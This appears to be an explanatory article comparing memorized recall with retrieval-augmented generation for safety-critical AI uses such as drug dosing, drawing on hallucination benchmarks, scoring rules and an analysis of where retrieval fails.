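# Memorized facts or cited retrieval in safety-critical AI

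## How an AI system recalls a fact and how it looks one up

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They can answer a factual question in two ways. In recall, also called parametric or closed-book answering, the model answers from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, without consulting any document. In retrieval, software fetches documents when the question is asked and gives them to the model to answer from. The standard design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which places the retrieved passages in the model's input before it writes.

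Suppose a hospital doctor asks for the maximum daily dose of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, in a patient with a glomerular filtration rate (GFR) of 25 ml/min. GFR measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, and 25 is a severe reduction. Slow filtering can let a drug build up, so a dose that suits most adults may be too high for this patient. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) tested four chatbots on questions like this, using the records of 100 patients from a geriatric hospital. Each prompt listed the patient's GFR and medication, asked whether the doses needed adjusting, and requested sources. The researchers graded the possible harm of each reply on a World Health Organization scale from none to death. For three of the four chatbots, possible harm rose as kidney function fell.

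A use of AI is safety-critical when a wrong answer can cause serious harm before anyone catches it. This depends on how the model is used, not on the model itself. A wrong answer to the ramipril question loses a pharmacy student a mark if they are using a chatbot to study for an exam, but it can injure the patient if the doctor copies it into a prescription.

### Recall

During training, the model predicts the next token in a vast amount of text, and after each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right tokens slightly more probable. Factual knowledge accumulates as a by-product, because facts such as the usual strength of a tablet or the capital of a country help to predict text, and no step in training stores a fact at a designated location.

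Researchers can test how widely a fact is spread through a model by changing the model's internal values while it answers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, had two open models complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". A model processes each token through a stack of layers. The researchers replaced the internal values for Merkel, layer by layer, with values from a matching sentence about Bill Gates, and checked where the model still answered "German". Producing a fact took about six steps through a 32-layer model and about eight through a 36-layer one, often with gaps between them. For roughly four facts in five, they also found a second route through deeper layers. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) adds that the same fact depends on different weights when the question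 is posed as a different task. A hospital therefore cannot check what a model has stored about ramipril by looking up a single entry.

A model's weights can also hold only a limited amount of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of roughly two to four bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, OLMo-2-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, can hold 8 to 16 gigabytes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts its training text at 4.6 trillion tokens, which leaves less than 0.03 bits per token. The model therefore can't keep most of the detail, and it is more likely to lose a dose limit that appears in only a few documents than a fact repeated on thousands of pages.

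The weights also don't record which document each fact came from. Liu and colleagues built a tool that searches OLMo's entire training set in under five seconds for word-for-word matches with an answer, but they warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. The tool also needs the full training data, which companies often don't release. Other methods estimate which training texts influenced an answer, but *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that the influential texts were not always the ones that contained the fact. A model can write a reference when asked, but without a lookup it predicts the reference in the same way as the rest of the answer.

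Recall is therefore weak on auditability, which is how well an outsider can establish what an answer was based on and whether that basis was sound. The doctor cannot find out whether the ramipril figure came from a current drug label, an old textbook or a forum post.

A model's weights hold no information from after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The version of GPT-4o that Barbonus and colleagues used in October 2024 had a cutoff of October 1, 2023. If a regulator had lowered a dose limit in the spring of 2024, the model could not have recalled the new limit.

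When a model's weights lack a fact, the model can still produce a plausible answer, and a plausible but wrong dose reads just like a correct one. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that its stated source does not support. A correct dose with a citation to the wrong drug's label is therefore also a hallucination. Studies define the term differently, so a hallucination rate means little without the study's definition. When the model lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer, the safer behavior is abstention, which means declining to answer.

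### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval starts before anyone asks a question, when software splits the corpus, the set of documents that the system can search, into passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term RAG, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For a medical system, *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) split 1,343 drug monographs from LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage, into 8,759 segments. A passage of fixed length can break off in the middle of a thought, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. In a ramipril monograph, that could separate a row of doses from the heading that gives the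 kidney function they apply to.

Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The same model converts the doctor's question into a vector, and the system ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to it. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this the system's primary decision-making step, since it determines which parts of the corpus the language model will see.

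Searching by meaning is not quite suited to dosing questions, because it may rank a passage about a related drug close to one about ramipril. Many systems therefore also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings. Tang and colleagues consider keyword matching often the safer choice for proper names and identifiers, although it misses passages that say the same thing in other words.

The system then inserts the best *k* passages into the model's input alongside the question. The sample program in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) fetches 200 candidates and uses a default *k* of eight. A small *k* may leave out the passage that matters, but models make poorer use of the long inputs that a large *k* produces. The model then writes its answer and attaches a citation to each claim. It generates these citations as part of the text, so it can cite a passage it never used. *Attributable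 Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) both examine this failure.

### The same process as a formula

Lewis and colleagues expressed retrieval and writing as a single probability:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(document | question) × p(answer | question, document)

The sum runs over the retrieved documents, here the top *k* passages. p(document | question) is the weight the retriever gives a passage. To compute it, the retriever takes the inner product of the question's vector and the passage's vector, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to one. p(answer | question, document) is the probability that the model writes this answer when given the question and that passage.

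Take two passages for the ramipril question. Passage A gives the limit for severe kidney impairment and receives a weight of 0.7. With A in its input, the model writes the correct limit with probability 0.9. Passage B covers the ordinary adult dose and receives a weight of 0.3, and from B the model reaches the correct limit with probability 0.2. Together:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

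If the retriever instead gives A a weight of 0.3 and B, the wrong passage, a weight of 0.7, the total drops to 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, although the model is as good as before. B's inner product has to be only about 0.85 higher than A's to produce this split.

The 0.69 is the chance that the system writes this particular answer, not the chance that the answer is true. If passage A comes from a superseded label, the system will write the superseded limit with the same probability. The other 0.31 goes to other answers, so a doctor who asks twice may get two different doses. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) found this variation in antibiotic doses for patients with kidney failure. They put each prompt to the same chatbot three times in mid-2025, and the highest daily dose from ChatGPT was on average more than five times the lowest. The spread was much smaller, about 50%,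 for OpenEvidence, a medical service that cited real sources in every answer.

Most current systems put all *k* passages into one prompt and have the model generate one answer, instead of literally computing the sum. The formula still describes what can go wrong, because the answer depends on which passages the system retrieves and how the model uses them.

### Three designs

A buyer will meet three designs, which differ in what an answer can draw on and in who controls it.

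| Design | What the answer can draw on | Who controls the documents | What triggers a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | The weights | Nobody, as there are none | Nothing |
| Retrieval from a curated corpus | The weights and a chosen collection | The organization that maintains the collection | Usually every question |
| Open-web search by the model | The weights and whatever a search engine returns | Website owners and the search company | The model, question by question |

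A curated corpus can be a hospital's drug formulary or a law firm's files. Johnston's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* mentions Harvey, a startup whose product searches a law firm's own databases. In the simplest systems that search such a corpus, the designer fixes the sequence of steps and every question triggers a search. Some newer systems let the model decide whether to search, so a buyer should ask which kind a product uses.

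Models differ widely in how often they choose to search the open web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. The operator's standing instructions also affected how often a model searched. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. In logs that users donated, travel questions led to a search more often than health questions did. A hospital that approves "a chatbot with web search" may therefore get an answer to the ramipril question from the model's memory alone, and changing the model or its settings can affect whether the chatbot searches.

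Researchers disagree on how well models decide when to search. Tang and colleagues describe them as poor judges of the limits of their own knowledge. Amani and colleagues are more favorable because models' answers scored higher for factual accuracy when they didn't search than when they did. But the prompts answered without searching may have been easier, and a high average score doesn't rule out a serious error, such as a wrong drug dose.

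### Memory at work in every design

A model that is given documents still needs its weights to read them. For example, a drug label may set its limits by creatinine clearance (CrCl), while the doctor's question gives a glomerular filtration rate (GFR). Both describe kidney function, but they are different measurements, and unless the passage explains how they relate, the model has to supply that from its training.

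A model can also answer from memory when the retrieved passages lack the answer. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), three more recent models were each right over 35% of the time on another test when the passages were insufficient, partly by drawing on memory. This helps with trivia questions, but in the ramipril case a figure from the model's weights can end up in an answer that appears to come from the label.

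A model's memory can influence a search before any document is retrieved. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the queries of search agents, which are models that search repeatedly while working on a hard question. More than half of the queries built on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

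Retrieved documents can also outweigh what the model memorized. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly when it searched a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, but only 12% when it searched a 2018 copy, because that copy listed their successors.

Designers can push a system further in that direction by instructing the model to answer only from the passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested this on a small model with 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects. Without documents, the model answered 83.7% correctly. Given three true but irrelevant passages and the strict instruction, it abstained in all 147 runs. The test covered only one small model, and others may follow such an instruction less faithfully. For a ramipril dose, though, "not enough information" is probably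 the better failure, because it sends the doctor to the label.

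## Measuring how often recall is wrong

To measure recall, a tester asks a model factual questions with known answers, gives it no documents or search tools, and scores its answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this kind, *AA-Omniscience*, for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded ambiguous ones. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the energy content of coal coke (24.8 million Btu per short ton).

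A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On the coal question, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it would need to check a reliable table, that counts as not attempted. Before answering, the tested model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

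Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so ranking models by accuracy can be misleading. When Jackson and colleagues ran the first version, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus 36%, but GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Claude on about 31%.

Jackson and colleagues therefore report two more measures:

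accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right one. It is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 9 wrong and abstains on 1, its hallucination rate is 90%, although only 9 of its 99 answers are wrong.

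A low hallucination rate does not make a model useful. The lowest rate on an older leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that has little room to store facts. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025.

Companies also publish their own hallucination rates, which can measure something else. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% for its model Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the model's rate at 51%. OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis' rates are unlikely to measure the same quantity. Buyers should ask which questions a vendor used and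 what the numerator and denominator were.

### Equal net scores, unequal risk

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

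On the new leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference means that it answers about 22 questions in 100 incorrectly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it is at most Fable's 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, that limits Argon's accuracy to about 48%. The table uses this upper limit as Argon's accuracy. It also includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%.

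| Model | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Partly correct or not attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 54 |

A hospital should not treat Fable and Argon alike. On 1,000 such questions, Fable would give 200 more correct answers than Argon and 200 more wrong ones. When Argon declines a question, the doctor has to open the drug label, which takes a few minutes, but a doctor who gets a wrong dose from Fable may have no reason to open it. Leaving aside partly correct replies, about 24% of the answers Fable gives are wrong, compared with 4% of Argon's. If Argon's accuracy is below 48%, it is less useful than the table suggests, but it would still be wrong on at most about 4 questions in 100.

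A doctor who asks mostly routine questions should see lower error rates than these from either model. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them out on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The scores also apply only to the settings tested. Fable ran at its maximum effort, and its setup sends some requests to another Claude model when they trigger a safety filter. A hospital that buys a cheaper setting needs figures for that setting.

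### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains these errors partly by the training text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that hasn't seen the date often enough can only produce a plausible one. Dose limits are in between. A model can learn that drugs cleared by the kidneys need lower doses when the kidneys fail, but it can't derive the exact limit for ramipril from that rule.

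The paper connects the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many facts of one kind appear only once, many others of that kind probably don't appear at all, and the model has to guess those.

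Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will keep the version that guesses.

Recent results suggest that models have a strong tendency to guess but that developers can reduce it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the first version of the test, despite the instruction to admit ignorance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher. A model can therefore guess less without giving fewer correct answers. The results don't prove that grading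 causes the guessing, since the two OpenAI models probably differ in many other ways.

### Setting the price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the grading so that a wrong answer costs points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

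p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the grader sets k/(1 + k) equal to *t* and solves for *k*:

k = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.99 raises the penalty to 99 points.

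The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model's confidence is above a threshold of 0.5. Few doctors would want a ramipril dose from a model that is 55% sure of it, though this threshold may be reasonable for a quiz.

With a cost of 9, the three models in the table come out very differently:

- Claude Fable 5.1: 68 − 9 × 22 = −130
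- Gemini 4 Carbon: 59 − 9 × 5 = 14
- Gemini 4 Argon: 48 − 9 × 2 = 30

Rounding can shift these totals by a few points, but not enough to change the order. At this penalty, a model that never answered would outscore Fable. On the table's figures, Fable outscores Argon only when the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than the credit for a correct one. Carbon outscores Argon until the penalty reaches about four times the credit.

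The penalty for a wrong answer also affects whether an upgrade is an improvement. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with 5.1, accuracy on the first version of the test rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. In 1,000 questions, that is about 18 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones. The net score did not change, and Artificial Analysis describes the two effects as canceling out, but they cancel only if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, the upgrade lowers the score by about 14 points per 100 questions.

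The rule depends on the model accurately estimating how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time will keep answering when it should abstain. Using the same penalty for every wrong answer is also crude, because a wrong approval date for ramipril does far less harm than a wrong dose. The totals above also come from runs in which the models were not told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the confidence threshold in the question itself, so a hospital could add "answer only if you are more than 90% sure" to its standing instructions and measure whether the model complies.

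### How another test rewards guessing

Google researchers maintain a second widely used test of recall, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They cut OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, from 4,326 questions to 1,000 because the original contained wrong answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The best score in their paper was 55.6, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times.

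That number is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. It simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

The F1 formula penalizes wrong answers only lightly. One more guess adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the score, on average, whenever that chance is more than half the current F1. For a model with an F1 of 55.6, that means any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right. The threshold never exceeds 50%, even for a nearly perfect model.

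Leaving out partly correct replies, the AA-Omniscience figures would give Fable an F1 score of about 72 and Argon 64. Fable would rank clearly first even though it gives about eleven times as many wrong answers as Argon. A high SimpleQA Verified score is therefore good evidence that a model knows many obscure facts, but weak evidence that people can safely rely on its answers without checking them.

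Two of the test's design choices also matter to a hospital. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because their sources were on websites that restrict how AI companies use their content, so the test may overstate recall for a drug reference behind such restrictions. They also accepted a range around many numerical answers because sources differ slightly on, say, the longitude of a city, but a dose limit usually allows no such range.

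### Health and law

A high overall score does not guarantee a high score in a particular field. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall net score and the best score in law, but xAI's Grok 4 led in health. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rankings are out of date, but a buyer still has reason to ask for results by field.

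The current leaderboard breaks scores down by field, but Artificial Analysis scales them against the other models, with green for the best in a field and red for the worst. A hospital can see from a green cell under health that a model did better than its rivals, but not how often it was wrong. Finer breakdowns have too few questions per topic to measure error rates precisely. Spreading 3,000 questions evenly over 42 topics would leave about 71 per topic, and an error rate of 22% measured on 71 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

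General rankings are even less useful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. Hallucination counts for only 5% of that index. If a model's hallucination rate rose from 4% to 69%, roughly the gap between Argon and Fable 5.1, its index score would fall by just over 3 points.

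A hospital or law firm that wants to rely on recall therefore has to run its own test. It can write questions from its own reference works, include the rare cases that worry it most, and count wrong answers separately from abstentions. The lower the error rate it can accept, the more questions it needs. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding no errors in 300 questions supports a claim that the error rate is below 1% for questions like those in the test. With only 30 questions, the same result would support a claim that the rate is below about 10%.

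### The case for recall

Recall avoids the time and cost of a search, has no search step that can return the wrong passage, and needs no corpus for someone to maintain. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs knowledge of its own even when it can search, because it has to understand a question's context and abbreviations before it can write a good query. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark scores models on recall and search separately (Google DeepMind, 2025).

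Recall is strongest on facts that many documents repeat and that rarely change. In their 2023 paper *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested this with about 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Models without retrieval were competitive on popular subjects but did badly on obscure ones. Increasing model size helped mainly on popular subjects. On obscure ones, adding retrieval to a small model helped more than making it many times larger.

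Models have improved greatly since then, including on specialist facts. The highest accuracy on the first version of AA-Omniscience rose from 39% in late 2025 to 67% in September 2026. The 2023 results therefore understate how much specialist knowledge today's models can recall. But the model that reached 67% still answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly.

A user still can't see which facts the training text covered well. A good model will very likely recall the ordinary adult dose of ramipril correctly. The dose limit for a patient with a GFR of 25 is a much rarer fact, and unless the model abstains, the doctor can't tell that this answer is less reliable.

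## Measuring what retrieval improves and where it fails

Retrieval can address this problem because it gives both the model and the doctor a document to check. The simplest way to measure how much it helps is to ask one model the same questions with and without documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. From memory, the model answered 28.6% correctly and got more than half wrong. With OpenAI's document search, it answered 94.8% correctly and got about 2% wrong. The researchers are from CustomGPT.ai, which sells a rival retrieval product, so they had an interest in making retrieval look good but no reason to favor OpenAI.

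This is close to a best case because the researchers had collected one web page for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 pages contained the answer. The answers were also short, such as a name or a date, but a doctor who asks how to treat a patient with failing kidneys will get several paragraphs, and any sentence in them can be wrong.

### Long answers with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for long answers with 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, academic research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Most of the law questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, the medical ones from published treatment guidelines, and the research ones from abstracts of scientific papers. One medical question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, including how they work and what they target. After the tested model answers,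 a second model takes the user's role and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Software then breaks each answer into single claims. A grading model looks up the source each claim cites and reads the relevant parts of the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example from the paper, a claim cites a real article about SimpleQA but describes its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although according to the article, the answers must not change over time. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the grader checks them for software packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole answer.

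To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues scored only 100 conversations each in law, research and medicine, though they scored all 200 in coding. They report results with web search for two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. The table shows the percentage of claims that were hallucinations. For coding, it shows the percentage of answers that contained a hallucination.

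| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, from memory | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. But 29% of the medical claims that Opus made with search lacked a sound source. Both companies have since released newer models, which probably do better. Without search, OpenAI's average rate had already fallen from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning off.

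Two results were slightly worse with search, GPT-5.2-thinking's in law and Opus's in coding. They show no clear benefit from search, but they aren't good evidence that it does harm. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 answers, so chance alone could produce differences of two or three points. GPT-5.2's rate in law also varied by more than that when the researchers changed how much the model reasoned, from 28.8% at low effort to 33.5% at medium.

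The test penalizes answering from memory more than a plain accuracy test would, because the model must also recall its references, and a correct dose with an invented reference counts as a hallucination. Opus's 85.6% hallucination rate in medicine therefore doesn't mean that 85.6% of its medical claims were false. Part of the improvement with search comes from the fact that copying a reference is easier than remembering one.

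If doctors will check the answers, the full rate is the right one, because nobody can verify a dose from a paper that doesn't exist. If the hospital only wants to know how often the dose is wrong, the test probably overstates what retrieval adds. The test is also lenient in that it passes claims supported by their sources even when those sources are out of date.

### Invented references and misused ones

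For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference was invented or wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim. These overlap because an invented paper can't support a claim. The last column subtracts the rate of invented or wrong references from the overall hallucination rate, leaving the rate of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

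| Model, research questions | Invented or wrong reference (%) | Claim not supported (%) | Real source, unsupported claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, from memory | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |

Search removed most of the invented references from both models' answers. It also halved the rate of misused sources in Opus's answers, but barely reduced it in GPT-5.2-thinking's. Misused sources are harder for a reader to catch than invented ones. A doctor can discover within seconds that a paper doesn't exist, but has to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't contain the stated dose. Two postgraduate students who checked about 120 claims by hand for the researchers took around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim.

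Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models misused sources. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model may have cited a paper after seeing only a summary. Claude also cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT cited more research papers, so Opus's lower rate of misuse may partly reflect its choice of sources. An encyclopedia page is easier to report correctly than a clinical trial, but it is a weaker authority for a dose.

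Models did worse in long conversations in the three fields that required citations. Their earlier answers remain in the input, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. A doctor who moves on to another patient should probably start a new conversation.

The grading model makes mistakes too. It agreed with the two students on 97.0% of judgments about whether a reference was real, but on only 87.9% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about support. A gap of a few points between two systems therefore means little, but a fall from 84% to 30% is too large for grading errors to explain.

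### Recall and search on different questions

Google's FACTS benchmark covers more models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 on 2,104 questions to answer from memory and 1,884 to answer with search. Every model uses the same search engine in the search test, so the differences come from how the models use it. The table shows results per 100 questions for four of the models. The rest of each hundred are questions the model declined.

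| Model | Recall: correct | Recall: wrong | Search: correct | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 22 | 84 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 31 | 78 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 55 | 73 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 16 | 68 | 10 |

Opus gave 31 correct answers on the recall test and 73 on the search test, but the tests use different questions, so the difference doesn't measure how much search helped. For the recall test, Cheng and colleagues kept questions that had an answer in Wikipedia and that five open models had all failed to answer from memory. One question is about the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical. The search questions usually take several steps. In one, the model is given a drug's database number and must find the month of 2017 in which the European Medicines Agency granted the drug orphan status, which is for treatments of rare diseases. The researchers also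 removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

On one group of search questions, the Gemini models available at the time scored 30% without search and 38% on the same questions with it. That 8-point gain is far smaller than GPT-5.4's 66-point gain on SimpleQA Verified. The Gemini models were older, but the questions also differed. Each needed two facts, and the model had to find the first before it could search for the second. Retrieval helps most when one document answers the question. A dosing question can also need two documents, for example if the patient's other drugs affect the limit.

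GPT-5 mini ranked second to last in recall but seventh in search, where it gave slightly fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in both tests. The accuracy gap between the best and worst models was about 61 points from memory but only 24 points with search. A hospital buying a retrieval system therefore shouldn't choose the model by its recall score.

Another part of FACTS gives the model a document and tells it to answer from that document alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2. OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2, although it answered 75% of the search questions correctly. Finding a fact and staying within a document therefore appear to be separate skills.

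A Gemini model ranks first, but this result calls for some caution because Google wrote the benchmark and Gemini models grade the recall and search answers. Cheng and colleagues also tried a panel of graders from three companies on the recall questions and got the same ranking. According to Google DeepMind, the data science platform Kaggle, which Google owns, keeps the private half of the questions, tests the models and hosts a public leaderboard. The table dates from December 2025, so buyers can check the leaderboard for newer models.

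### Five ways for a lookup to fail

The scores measure how often retrieval systems fail but not why, and the fix depends on the cause. In the ramipril case, the answer can go wrong at five points.

| Failure | Ramipril example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The document is missing | The hospital's formulary has no entry on ramipril in kidney disease | Add the document |
| The search misses the passage | The entry exists, but the search returns passages about a related drug | Change how the system splits or searches the corpus |
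| The passages are insufficient | A passage advises a lower dose but gives no figure | Search again or decline |
| The model misreads the passage | It takes the limit from the row for moderate kidney impairment | Use a better model and show the doctor the passage |
| The model adds a detail | The limit is correct, but the advice on blood tests comes from memory | Check each claim against the passage |

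The 2024 paper *Sufficient Context* calls retrieved text sufficient when it contains the information needed for a definitive answer. Insufficient passages are easy to overlook because they can still closely match the question. A passage can be about the right drug and rank first in the search without giving the figure the question asks for.

Do Rosario and colleagues found that wrong answers nearly always came with sources attached. Excluding the 18 questions that could not be answered from the corpus, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers in about 3,000 attempts, and 98% of them cited a source. Google's product gave 70, all with retrieved text attached. OpenAI's product did not expose comparable data. The researchers recorded only whether the search had returned text, not whether the text contained the answer. They think the usual cause was that the search returned text that didn't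 settle the question and the model answered anyway.

The researchers checked the retrieved text more closely in pilot runs of their own product. In a third of the failures, the text contained the correct answer, but the model either declined to answer or answered incorrectly.

A hospital can estimate how these failures add up by measuring three rates. Suppose the formulary covers 95% of the doctors' questions. When it does, the search returns a sufficient passage 90% of the time, and when it has such a passage, the model reports it faithfully 95% of the time. The share of questions that get a correct, supported answer is

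0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Each step looks good on its own, yet the system fails to give a supported answer to about 19% of the questions. The losses are

- 5% because the document is missing
- 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% because the search doesn't return a sufficient passage
- 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 4.3% because the model misreads the passage or adds to it

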